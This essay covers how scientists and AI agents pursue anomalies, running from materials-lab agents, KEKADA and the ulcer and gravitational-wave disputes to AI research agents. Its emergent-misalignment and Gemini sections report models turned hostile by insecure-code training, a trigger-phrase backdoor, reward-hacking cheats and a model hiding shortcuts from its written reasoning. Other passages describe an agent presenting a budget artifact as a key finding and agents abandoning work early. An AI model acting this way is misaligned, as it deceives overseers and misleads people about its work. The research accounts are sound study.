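In one case, adding indium to a lithium iron chloride had raised its conductivity from 0.011 to 0.027 millisiemens per centimeter. The agent asked whether the cause was gaps in the crystal where lithium was missing, or an undetected material containing indium. It designed a sample with the same shortage of lithium but no indium, and its conductivity was higher still, at 0.043. A trend-finding agent then tried the same change in a lithium manganese chloride and raised its conductivity about thirtyfold. Other chemists had already reported a similar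 manganese compound, so this was a rediscovery, but the test without indium was well chosen because it could have counted against either explanation.

In another case, the agent noticed signs that the ingredients of a manganese–scandium sample had not fully reacted at 450°C. It raised the temperature in steps to 550°C, and a sample with a slightly different recipe reached 0.144, one of the best results of the campaign. The original had reached 0.046.

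The agent could not resolve a third anomaly. Some samples containing yttrium and indium conducted well but always included 15 to 30% of a second material, a known fast conductor that the agent suspected was partly responsible. Fei and colleagues had told the agents to prioritize spinels, so the agents kept trying to remove the second material. They never removed it completely while keeping the conductivity high, which suggests that the suspicion was correct. Under a different goal, the second material might have been worth pursuing. The value of an anomaly depends on the aim that people give the agent, much as Kellner's interest in muscle made the ears less valuable to him.

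The agents also often attributed differences in conductivity to how metal atoms arrange themselves in the crystal, which the laboratory had no instrument to check. Such a hypothesis, however plausible, was a poor choice there because the available methods couldn't test it. An agent could mark it as untestable for now and recommend that someone with the right instrument test it.

It is hard to say how much the abnormality-detection agent contributed. Of the first 75 samples that the agents proposed, one (1.33%) was both a good conductor and nearly pure spinel, compared with four (5.33%) of the last 75. That increase covers all the agents together, and if the success rate had not changed, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the later group about 18% of the time. A second campaign without the abnormality-detection agent would be a better test of its value.

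### Choosing what to report

The laboratory's agent had a definition of an anomaly and a clear target. Models do worse when they have to judge what matters. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, which graded the work by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts.

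*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round of the tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with too low a token budget (the limit on how much text a model may produce), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Which findings count as "key" is partly a matter of taste, and Epoch AI's staff were applying their own, but the problem with the token budget didn't depend on taste. Missing answers in more than a fifth of the runs were worth investigating, but GPT-6 Astra treated them as a result without checking the cause. It could have rerun a few of the failed cases with a larger budget. If the answers had appeared, that would have shown that the finding was about its own settings.

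A scaffold can require this step. Before an agent leads a report with an unexpected result, it would have to name the artifact most likely to explain it, run the easiest test that could expose that artifact, and include the outcome. For each anomaly it leaves out, it would estimate how likely the anomaly is to be real, how valuable it would be if so, and how much effort a pilot would take. A person could then see whether the agent dropped an anomaly because it looked like an artifact or because it seemed unimportant, and could overrule the agent by ordering a pilot.

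## Turning an anomaly into a research question

In 1935 Herbert Simon, then a student at the University of Chicago, studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying the people who led activities on them. His economics courses had taught him that the next dollar should bring the same return in either place, but he saw no sign that anyone in Milwaukee thought this way. Simon (1987) recalls in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* that he then realized he didn't see how anyone could, because there was no obvious way to weigh better leadership against better-kept grounds.

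Simon turned what he found odd into a research question by asking how people decide when they can't do the calculation that economic theory expects of them. He could look for an answer on the spot. Officials in charge of activities wanted more money for leaders, while those in charge of the grounds wanted more for maintenance, so each group was pursuing its own department's goal instead of the city's. He worked on the wider question for 52 years. Simon was recalling these events half a century later, so the real sequence was probably messier. Still, he came across the problem while working on a different one for his professor, and he noticed it only because he knew some economics.

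### Finding the faulty assumption

An anomaly shows that one of a researcher's beliefs is wrong, but usually not which one. The philosopher Lindley Darden, who studied how biologists developed the theory of the gene between 1900 and about 1930, compares resolving an anomaly to repairing a machine. A mechanic confirms that the machine failed, works out which part is at fault, changes it and runs the machine again. If it still fails, the mechanic tries another repair or suspects another part.

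Early geneticists met a problem of this kind in yellow mice. If both parents carry one copy of a dominant gene, A, and one of its recessive form, a, Mendel's theory predicts one AA offspring for every two Aa and one aa. Yellow fur is dominant in mice. When the French biologist Lucien Cuénot crossed yellow mice early in the twentieth century, however, none of the yellow offspring he tested was AA.

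According to the theory, parents form eggs and sperm, these combine at random, and the embryos grow into mice. The theory could be wrong about any of these steps. Cuénot suspected the second, and proposed that a sperm carrying A never fertilizes an egg carrying A. Another possibility was that AA embryos form but die before birth.

These two explanations predict different ratios of yellow mice to others when two yellow mice breed. If Cuénot was right, the half of the eggs that carry A can combine only with sperm carrying a, so they all become yellow mice. The other half can combine with either kind of sperm, so half of them become yellow. That gives a ratio of three to one. If AA embryos die instead, the ratio is two to one. A geneticist could therefore investigate why there were no AA mice by counting offspring. In 1910 William Castle and Clarence Little found a ratio close to two to one.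 They also found that pairs of yellow mice had smaller litters, as they should if some embryos die.

Darden and several computer scientists tested these strategies by programming them. Their program represented Mendel's theory as a chain of steps and considered three kinds of fault at each one: an earlier change to the step's input, an error in the step itself, or a later change to its output. One version tried changes at random. A later version started from the exact difference between prediction and data, such as a missing AA group, and worked backward to the places where that group could have been lost, which narrowed the search a great deal. The program could adjust the proportions of offspring, but it couldn't generate the hypothesis that embryos had died, because the programmers hadn't included the fact that living things die.

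The program also took the data as correct and the theory as repairable, so it skipped the first step and ruled out replacing the theory. Darden offers the strategies as advice, not as an account of what geneticists thought. The surviving records are often too thin to show that. Thomas Hunt Morgan, one of the theory's main architects, for example, cleaned out his files every five years.

### A program that followed surprises

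Darden's program could detect an anomaly by comparing its prediction with a result that a person supplied, but it did not plan experiments. In the late 1980s Simon and Deepak Kulkarni had built a program called KEKADA that planned experiments and focused on any new anomaly they produced. They based it on the work of the biochemist Hans Krebs. In 1932 Krebs and his assistant Kurt Henseleit worked out how the liver makes urea, the substance in which mammals get rid of waste nitrogen. A molecule called ornithine combines with ammonia and carbon dioxide to form citrulline. Citrulline takes up more ammonia and becomes arginine, which then splits into urea and ornithine. The ornithine can be reused, so a small amount of it can produce a lot of urea. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *urea cycle*, this was the first cycle of its kind that anyone had worked out.

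Before each experiment, the program in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) records which substances should appear and a lower and an upper limit for any quantity. It counts a result that doesn't match these predictions as a surprise. For example, it might predict that liver tissue will produce urea at a rate between 2 and 10 units, so a rate of 20 would be a surprise. This test is cruder than Bayesian surprise because it ignores how far outside the limits a result falls.

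After a surprise, KEKADA proposes hypotheses, picks one according to built-in priorities, and designs experiments to test it. Kulkarni and Simon describe five main strategies:

- Change the apparatus to make the effect larger.
- If the process has several stages, look for the one that is misbehaving.
- Test related substances to see how general the effect is.
- Leave out one ingredient at a time to see which are necessary.
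- Look for a connection with other anomalies that involve the same substance.

If an experiment produces another surprise, the program abandons what it was doing and starts again from the new one.

Kulkarni and Simon report that their program KEKADA rediscovered the urea cycle, but the run they describe in detail concerns Krebs's next discovery, from 1933. They began by telling the program that kidney tissue given ornithine had unexpectedly produced ammonia. It tried and failed to enlarge the effect. It then tested amino acids besides ornithine, and after four of them produced ammonia, it treated the effect as general. It tested one of three possible reactions, in which oxygen removes the nitrogen-containing part of the amino acid, and the results fit.

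The program went on testing amino acids, predicting that each would behave like the rest. Glutamic acid produced less keto acid than predicted. KEKADA hypothesized that a side reaction was consuming the missing keto acid and added arsenite to block it. It predicted that the amount of ammonia would stay the same, but the ammonia increased too. This second surprise was more informative, because it suggested that something had been using up ammonia as well. The program checked whether related acids behaved the same way, found that they didn't, and then tried glutamic acid together with ammonia. They formed glutamine, and nobody before Krebs had known that glutamine played any part in metabolism.

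KEKADA had a lot of help. Kulkarni and Simon supplied the first surprise, the three candidate reactions, the classes each substance belonged to, and the priorities for choosing among hypotheses. A person also typed in the result of every experiment. Of the program's 43 rules, 28 were general and 15 applied only to a particular field such as biochemistry, but none was written for a single problem. The program also rediscovered the structure of alcohol and the fact that a changing current in one coil produces a current in another.

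Kulkarni and Simon took many of KEKADA's rules from a detailed history of Krebs's research, so it is not very impressive that the program could retrace his steps. Its successes outside biochemistry are better evidence that the rules are general, but its designers knew those answers too. Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, doubts that the program shows how Krebs thought, because scientists write notebooks to record results and procedures, not their thoughts. Henseleit also did much of the experimental work and kept the notes while Krebs worked on theory, whereas KEKADA models a single scientist. These are good objections to KEKADA as a model of human thinking, but they matter less to the question of whether a machine can get from a surprise to a useful experiment. The glutamine run shows that it can when the surprises are real.

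Kuhn thought that a scientist who stopped to examine every anomaly would seldom get anything done, yet KEKADA pursues each new surprise at once and usually forgets the last. It could do this because a person gave it results based on the historical record. In a laboratory where most surprises come from mistakes, the same policy would have it spend its time investigating problems like dirty glassware. Trickett and colleagues note that historical studies disagree about how scientists respond to surprises. Some found that famous researchers followed them up, while others found responses ranging from a change of theory to complete neglect. Kulkarni and Simon concede that their program would not make a good experimental scientist as it stands.

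### How insecure code led to a wider question

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and they say they found it by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they acquire in training. For that study, they had trained a model to write code with security holes. The model called its code insecure, which made sense, but it also rated itself as poorly aligned with human values. When the researchers asked it about other subjects, some of its answers were hostile to people.

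For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. The trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and in some of them it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%, which is a better estimate of how common the behavior was.

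The faulty assumption was that training on a narrow task changes behavior only on that task. Several explanations remained, so the researchers designed control experiments to separate them. To test whether any extra training on code would have the same effect, they trained a model on secure code, and it answered normally. To test whether the flawed code itself caused the misalignment, they kept that code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the misalignment almost entirely disappeared.

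The third possibility was that the training had only weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. To test this, the researchers compared the insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" model, trained to comply with such requests. On a standard test, the jailbroken model complied about 65% of the time and the insecure-code model about 4%, yet the insecure-code model gave far more misaligned answers to the open-ended questions, so the two models had different problems.

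The security-class experiment sharpened the question most, changing it from "Why does insecure code make a model hostile?" to "What does a model learn from deceiving users with insecure code that it does not learn from writing the same code at their request?" The researchers could not fully answer this, but the experiment suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. In another test, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent, so a safety test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

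Other groups then did much of what KEKADA's rules would have suggested. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues tested how general the effect was. They produced it by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters. They also raised the share of misaligned answers to about 40%, which made the effect easier to study.

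*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that normally accompanies text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the training makes a kind of character more active, and the model then answers questions about other subjects as that character too. Later in 2025, Anthropic found that misalignment spread in a similar way in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during realistic training. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere, which fits the security-class result. It is less clear why the same model answers normally most of the time.

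The original result wasn't obvious at the time, though this explanation can make it seem so. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible results that included their own, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones highly surprising.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Google described another accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts. This result was ambiguous, because the model could have taken fewer shortcuts or only mentioned fewer of them.

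To tell these apart, researchers have to identify shortcuts from what the model does, then check whether its reasoning mentions them. Google found that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave some shortcuts out of its reasoning, and Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what models write there.

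Google got a finding from the misplaced penalty by asking what the mistake had changed, when it could have just corrected the penalty and discarded the run. This question is often worth asking about artifacts in alignment research, because a training mistake is also an unplanned experiment, and sometimes one that nobody would have approved. It is still only one run, so deliberately repeating it with a smaller model would help show how far the result generalizes.

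### Whether models pose good questions

In these cases, people found the questions. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what models propose. The team collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. From each one, they extracted the puzzle it addressed and the background facts, leaving out the scientists' own hypotheses. They gave this material to 26 models, asked for hypotheses, and sent each preprint's author five that differed clearly from one another. In all, 6,749 scientists rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and whether they would adopt them.

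Models that reasoned at length before answering covered a wider range of ideas than those that didn't, which tended to propose similar ones. But every model proposed null hypotheses far less often than humans, who also propose them infrequently. A null hypothesis states that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this tendency from the scientific literature, because scientists seldom publish experiments that found no effect.

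This weakness matters a lot for anomalies because "the effect is an artifact" is usually a null hypothesis, and so is the idea behind a good control. For example, someone had to think that the same insecure code might have no effect if the user had asked for it. But Bao and colleagues measured what the models proposed without being asked for a null hypothesis, and a scaffold can easily include that request. It could require an agent to name, for every anomaly, one change that should make the effect disappear if the agent's explanation is right.

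The scientists' ratings are an imperfect measure of how good an idea is. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, although they rated these as less novel. An idea's probability counted about two and a half times as much as its novelty or feasibility. An anomaly that deserves attention often suggests improbable hypotheses, which people with these preferences would tend to pass over.

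Other models were poor substitutes for the scientists. When Bao and colleagues asked three of them to rate the same ideas, the models' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' (1 would be perfect agreement) and clustered in the upper middle of the scale. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Given two ideas in biology, it agreed with a scientist 69% of the time about which was more novel. For comparison, pairs of conference reviewers agreed 61% of the time about which of two papers was better, although they were judging finished papers, not hypotheses.

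The study's larger limitation is that every model received a puzzle that a scientist had already found. The models proposed answers, but nobody tested whether they could have found the puzzle themselves. Many of the models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

Amayuelas and colleagues address problem finding more directly. They divide research into answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and argue that developers of agents have concentrated on the first. A language model's weights stay fixed while it works, so raising the randomness of its output, generating many candidates or searching a library changes what it tries but not the model that produces its predictions. They call this stochastic exploration. They describe a curious agent that predicts what experiments will show and picks the most informative. This agent must also keep what it learns after the original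 observations have left its context window. For open-ended research, it must decide what to investigate.

Amayuelas and colleagues present an argument about design, not an experiment, and some of it depends on where in a system learning is taken to happen. An agent with fixed weights can still write down a hypothesis, revise it after a test and read it again next week. They allow for this because they judge the whole system and accept a written record as a place to store predictions. They leave open whether a model can also learn in the relevant sense just by reading its own recent results.

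Their conditions also reveal little about the quality of the questions. KEKADA comes close to meeting several of them with only 43 rules, because it predicted the result of each experiment, updated its confidence in hypotheses afterward, and focused on surprising results. But people supplied nearly all of its knowledge. A modern language model has far more knowledge of chemistry, but it may not stop to investigate when glutamic acid produces less keto acid than expected. An agent that combined KEKADA's methods with a language model's knowledge might do better.

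AI's record in mathematics shows how much models can do once somebody has posed the question. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI also gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and the model solved or made progress on 372.

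These models did have to pose some questions themselves, because a long proof depends on many smaller ones, such as which intermediate result would be enough to finish the argument. But they could use the theorem to judge which smaller questions were worth asking, and a proof or a counterexample would show that they had finished. An automated alignment researcher with a fixed score to improve has similar guidance. One that comes across a hostile answer from a model trained to write code has neither a theorem nor a score, so it has to decide for itself what would count as an explanation.

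## Persisting against consensus and knowing when to stop

A researcher who has turned an anomaly into a question may spend years on it while colleagues insist they already know the answer. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren spent years arguing that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Joseph Weber also spent years arguing that he had detected gravitational waves, but when he died in 2000, almost no other physicist believed him. Because these two cases were picked for their outcomes, they can't show how often persistence succeeds, but they do show what each side knew at the time.

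### Bacteria in the stomach

For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid. The slogan "no acid, no ulcer" dates from 1910, according to Hektoen International, and doctors relied on antacids and bland diets until acid-reducing drugs arrived in about 1976. Ulcers often came back after treatment. Kelly Shaw, in a history of the episode, points out that this did not count against the acid theory, which led doctors to expect relapses.

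Researchers had also been reporting spiral bacteria in the stomach for about a century. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for them in biopsies from more than 1,000 people and found none. He concluded that earlier researchers had seen contamination, and his study discouraged others from looking. But Palmer used a standard stain that shows these bacteria poorly, and examining more biopsies could not make up for that. Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed the bacteria in 1979 and used a silver stain to make them stand out.

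Marshall, a young doctor at the same hospital, joined him in 1981. They tried to grow the bacteria and succeeded when busy technicians left some culture plates alone over a long weekend in April 1982. According to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, they completed a study of 100 patients that May. Every patient with an ulcer of the duodenum (the first part of the intestine) had the bacteria, as did 80% of those with a stomach ulcer, but the bacteria were rare in people whose ulcers came from anti-inflammatory drugs.

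Only 13 of the patients had duodenal ulcers, and the Lasker Foundation's *gut feeling* quotes Marshall's later view that gastroenterologists were never going to accept a revolution on that basis. Even with so few patients, chance was an unlikely explanation. If two-thirds of all the patients carried the bacteria and the bacteria had nothing to do with ulcers, all 13 ulcer patients would carry them in only about one in 200 such studies ((2/3)¹³). A better objection was that the bacteria might be a result of the disease, since damaged tissue could be easier for them to colonize. Many people also carried them without having an ulcer.

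Marshall and Warren could answer these objections only with new experiments. In 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. He never developed an ulcer, despite the headline of Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. His experiment showed that the bacteria can inflame a healthy stomach, which made it less likely that they merely move into a damaged one. It did not show whether they cause ulcers.

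A treatment trial that Marshall, Warren and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 1988 provided much stronger evidence. They treated 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the bacteria, with drug combinations that eliminated the bacteria in only some of them. Among patients whose ulcers healed, 84% of those who still had the bacteria relapsed within a year, compared with 21% of those who had lost them. Other groups found similar results. In 1994, about 12 years into Marshall and Warren's effort, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry the bacterium, by then called *Helicobacter pylori*.

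Some researchers took Marshall's idea seriously before he drank the bacteria, although the popular story says the whole profession rejected it until then. *Delayed Gratification*, drawing on the philosopher Paul Thagard, recounts that microbiologists who heard him speak in Brussels in 1983 started their own projects to find the bacteria, while many gastroenterologists scoffed. *The Lancet* published the pair's findings in 1983 and 1984, but the organizers of a gastroenterology conference turned down their paper in 1983, which Marshall called the most painful rejection of his career. Part of the delay in accepting the idea had little to do with prejudice, because researchers had to find drugs that eliminated the bacteria and then wait a year to see whose ulcers returned. A gastroenterologist in 1983 could reasonably refuse to prescribe antibiotics for ulcers, but could not reasonably refuse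 to test them.

### Weber's gravitational waves

A gravitational wave is a ripple in space that slightly stretches and squeezes whatever it passes through. General relativity predicts such waves, and Weber, at the University of Maryland, built the first detectors for them. Physical Review Focus' *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* describes the detectors as aluminum cylinders about two meters long, hung on steel wires. A wave would make a cylinder ring, and crystals attached to it would turn the ringing into an electrical signal.

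Heat also makes the atoms in a cylinder jiggle, which produced signals almost as large as the ones Weber hoped to find. He therefore used two cylinders about 1,000 kilometers apart, one in Maryland and one near Chicago, and counted how often both signals rose above a threshold at nearly the same time. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, he shifted one record in time relative to the other and counted again. Real waves should produce extra coincidences only when the shift is zero. Virginia Trimble, an astronomer who was married to Weber, writes in her memoir *Wired by Weber* (2017) that physicists who search for gravitational waves still use this method.

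In 1969 Weber reported about two dozen coincidences in 81 days, and in 1970 he reported 311 in seven months, apparently coming from the center of the galaxy. The rate was about 1,000 times what physicists expected from general relativity. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010) recounts that the result was still credible enough for several groups to build their own detectors, and six of them found nothing.

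Physicists also found mistakes in Weber's analysis. Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged* (1974) prints a letter from Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, along with Weber's reply. Garwin reported that David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found an error in Weber's computer program that created nearly all of the coincidences on one four-day tape. Weber's group had also found an excess of coincidences between its detector and Douglass's, but it had overlooked that one clock was set to Eastern Daylight Time and the other to Greenwich Mean Time, which meant the matching signals were really four hours apart.

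Garwin suspected that the group was also choosing thresholds that gave the result it wanted. His colleague James Levine tested how much this could matter by generating two streams of random numbers and dividing them into 40 segments. For each segment, he tried three thresholds on each stream and kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the most coincidences. The total exceeded chance by six standard deviations, although there was nothing to detect. If the nine results for each segment had been independent, the best would have been about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. Over 40 segments, these excesses add up while random variation partly cancels, so the total would have been more than nine standard deviations too high (1.5 × √40). Levine's figure was lower because his nine combinations overlapped.

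Weber replied that his group had corrected the programming error and still found about eight events a day on that tape. He said that other laboratories had made larger errors in analyzing it, and that Garwin's detector was among the least sensitive in operation. He also cited an experiment in Munich and Frascati that had seen a significant number of coincidences. The experiment's final result, published in 1978, was negative. By 1975 most physicists had concluded that Weber's claim was unfounded.

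### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing the physicists in this dispute in 1972. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2016), he recalls noticing a circular problem in it, which he later named the experimenter's regress. A good detector is one that finds gravitational waves if they are there. If waves as strong as Weber reported were reaching the earth, the detectors that missed them were bad, and if not, Weber's detector was bad. But the physicists were still trying to find out whether such waves were reaching the earth, so they could not use the answer to judge the detectors.

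Collins concludes that repeating an experiment can't settle such a dispute by itself. A physicist who found no waves could attribute that either to their absence or to a lack of skill. In Collins's account, the dispute ended when Garwin became the first to say publicly and unequivocally that Weber was wrong, and others then began to interpret their own ambiguous results as evidence against Weber.

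Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian, replies that the critics had evidence about their detectors that did not depend on whether gravitational waves existed. They put pulses of known energy into their cylinders and detected them with their own method of analysis, but not with the one Weber preferred. Weber could not detect such pulses either. The groups also exchanged data and programs, and the critics searched their data with both methods. *Experiment in Physics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also notes that separate instruments are unlikely to share an error.

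Collins answers that a calibration pulse is not a gravitational wave, so Weber could have denied that calibrating with such pulses was a fair test and held out longer. Collins adds that he has never argued that the critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible.

Collins is right that no calibration can force a determined person to give in, but each way of resisting the evidence requires a further claim, which other people can often check. Weber admitted that the critics' method was better at finding short pulses but proposed that the real waves came in longer ones. Ronald Drever, who had a detector in Glasgow, had already looked for longer pulses and found none. Weber had also suggested that a wave might release energy stored in the cylinder, which would make the detector far more sensitive than theory implied. Drever fed pulses too weak to detect into his own cylinder for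 two months, and none became detectable. Franklin therefore better explains why physicists were justified in rejecting Weber's claim, though Collins may still be right about what prompted them to say so in public.

Weber kept going for another 25 years. Trimble writes that Weber's support from the National Science Foundation fell to $50,000 a year in 1975 and to nothing in some years. In 1984 Weber announced that others had confirmed his observations, citing an experiment he had done with a group in Rome and another at Stanford. The signal in the Rome data was significant in only one of three periods, each a few days long, and the Stanford group had not claimed to see any waves.

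He also proposed that a small sapphire crystal could stop neutrinos, and he reported that they exerted a force on such a crystal about 10²³ times as strong as accepted theory predicted. Several physicists found errors in his calculation. James Franson and Bryan Jacobs tested the idea anyway, reasoning that researchers should repeat a potentially important experiment even if nobody understands its result. They reported in 1992 that they had found no effect.

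In 2015 the LIGO observatory made the first generally accepted detection of gravitational waves. They were far too weak for Weber's cylinders to have picked up. He was therefore right that gravitational waves are detectable, but wrong to think he had detected them. His critics credit him with founding the field.

### Lakatos's test

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who wanted to improve on Kuhn's account, judged a series of theories instead of a single one. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968), he says a research program has a core that its supporters protect, surrounded by assumptions that they change when an observation conflicts with the program. He calls the program progressive if these changes predict new facts and at least some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away the conflicting observations.

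The test asks what each new version of a claim predicted and what happened next. For ulcers, the record looks like this:

| Year | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Stomach biopsies contain spiral bacteria | Palmer found none in more than 1,000 people |
| 1982 | Ulcer patients carry the bacteria | All 13 with duodenal ulcers did |
| 1983–84 | Other laboratories can find them too | They did |
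| 1984 | The bacteria inflame a healthy stomach | Marshall developed gastritis |
| 1988 | Ulcers stay away once the bacteria are gone | 21% relapsed, compared with 84% |

Weber's record started almost as well:

| Year | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Distant detectors respond together | Weber's appeared to |
| 1970 | The signals come from one direction | Weber reported this, but the pattern later disappeared |
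| 1972–75 | Other groups detect the waves | Six groups did not |
| 1973 | Cylinders release stored energy | Drever found no sign of it |
| 1976–78 | The waves suit Weber's method of analysis | The Munich–Frascati group tried a close version and found nothing |
| 1984–92 | A small crystal stops neutrinos | Franson and Jacobs found no effect |

Applying the test in 1970 would have led physicists to take Weber's program seriously. That would have been the right decision even though his claim was false, because within a few years other groups exposed the error and started a new field. By 1975 the test would have favored stopping, but physicists had already decided to stop. For ulcers, it would have led to the right decision from 1982 onward. In 1954, however, it would have led researchers to drop a true idea, and it could not have revealed that Palmer's stain was at fault. A failed prediction,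 like a null result from a pilot study, should therefore count for little until somebody shows that the method could have detected the effect. Weber's critics showed this with their calibration pulses. Palmer could have checked his stain by trying it on a stomach already known to contain the bacteria.

The neutrino episode shows another weakness of judging a program only by the novelty of its predictions. Weber's new prediction was bold, so someone using that test in 1984 might have called his program progressive again and waited eight years for the answer. It helps to count only predictions that people outside the original group have confirmed with their own equipment. Weber's program never had a success by that standard, whereas the ulcer program had its first within about two years.

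The test also sets no deadline. Lakatos wrote, as quoted in an Oxford Philosophical Society essay, that critics should treat "budding programmes" leniently. Paul Feyerabend objected that if it is reasonable to wait, it is always reasonable to wait a little longer. Lakatos accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating program if the scientist admits how badly it is doing, but he thought funders could refuse to pay for it. The test is therefore more useful for deciding what to fund than for deciding what to believe. After 1975, for example, a funder could have offered Weber enough money to test one new prediction at a time, with another group running each test.

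### Agents that gave up within hours

Weber persisted for too long, but recent agents have stopped too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Those researchers then graded the agents' work.

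One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits separately by changing its weights. The other asked for a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, a separate budget for computing, and access to the web. These are the authors' scores:

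| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems without help. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the ones the authors had tried first. But both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours and never made a fundamental change of direction afterward. The agent working on personality traits had planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but it stopped exploring after 5 hours, having seen some basic positive results from one of them.

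The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours using small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". A rough calculation supports him. Suppose each of six independent ideas has a 30% chance of working, and a small test detects a working idea half the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5% of the time. An idea that fails its test still has about an 18% chance of working, so if all six fail their tests, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them works. The agent had more reason to improve its tests than to conclude that the problem had no solution.

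Both agents could also ask for criticism. A separate copy of the model read each draft as a conference reviewer would, and it did not recommend acceptance in any of about 15 rounds. Its reviews raised many of the problems the human authors later found, such as hand-picked examples. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, an author of the personality paper, found the resulting text "dense and heavily hedged". One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight.

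The agents had plenty of resources left for a new attempt. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared the project finished seven hours before its deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agents could also have started copies with no memory of the failed approaches, but they rarely did.

To check whether the model or the scaffold had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. This agent also ran tests that were too small and reported a negative result. It managed its budget badly in a different way, spending almost all the money on trying out hypotheses in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. But it did use data that had changed in the real world, whereas the earlier agent had mostly altered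 data artificially.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Kirgis and colleagues point out. It covers two questions and five runs, including two pilots. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them toward negative results. A software fault reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's 5 times, and each reset erased some of the agent's working memory. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disagree with some of their coauthors about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early view. Stronger models have appeared since the study.

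The agents did give up appealing claims when their experiments failed, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they hid or misrepresented data. One agent also found that training a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly. This result interested Kirgis and colleagues, and it adds a useful control to the work on emergent misalignment.

### Giving in and failing to backtrack

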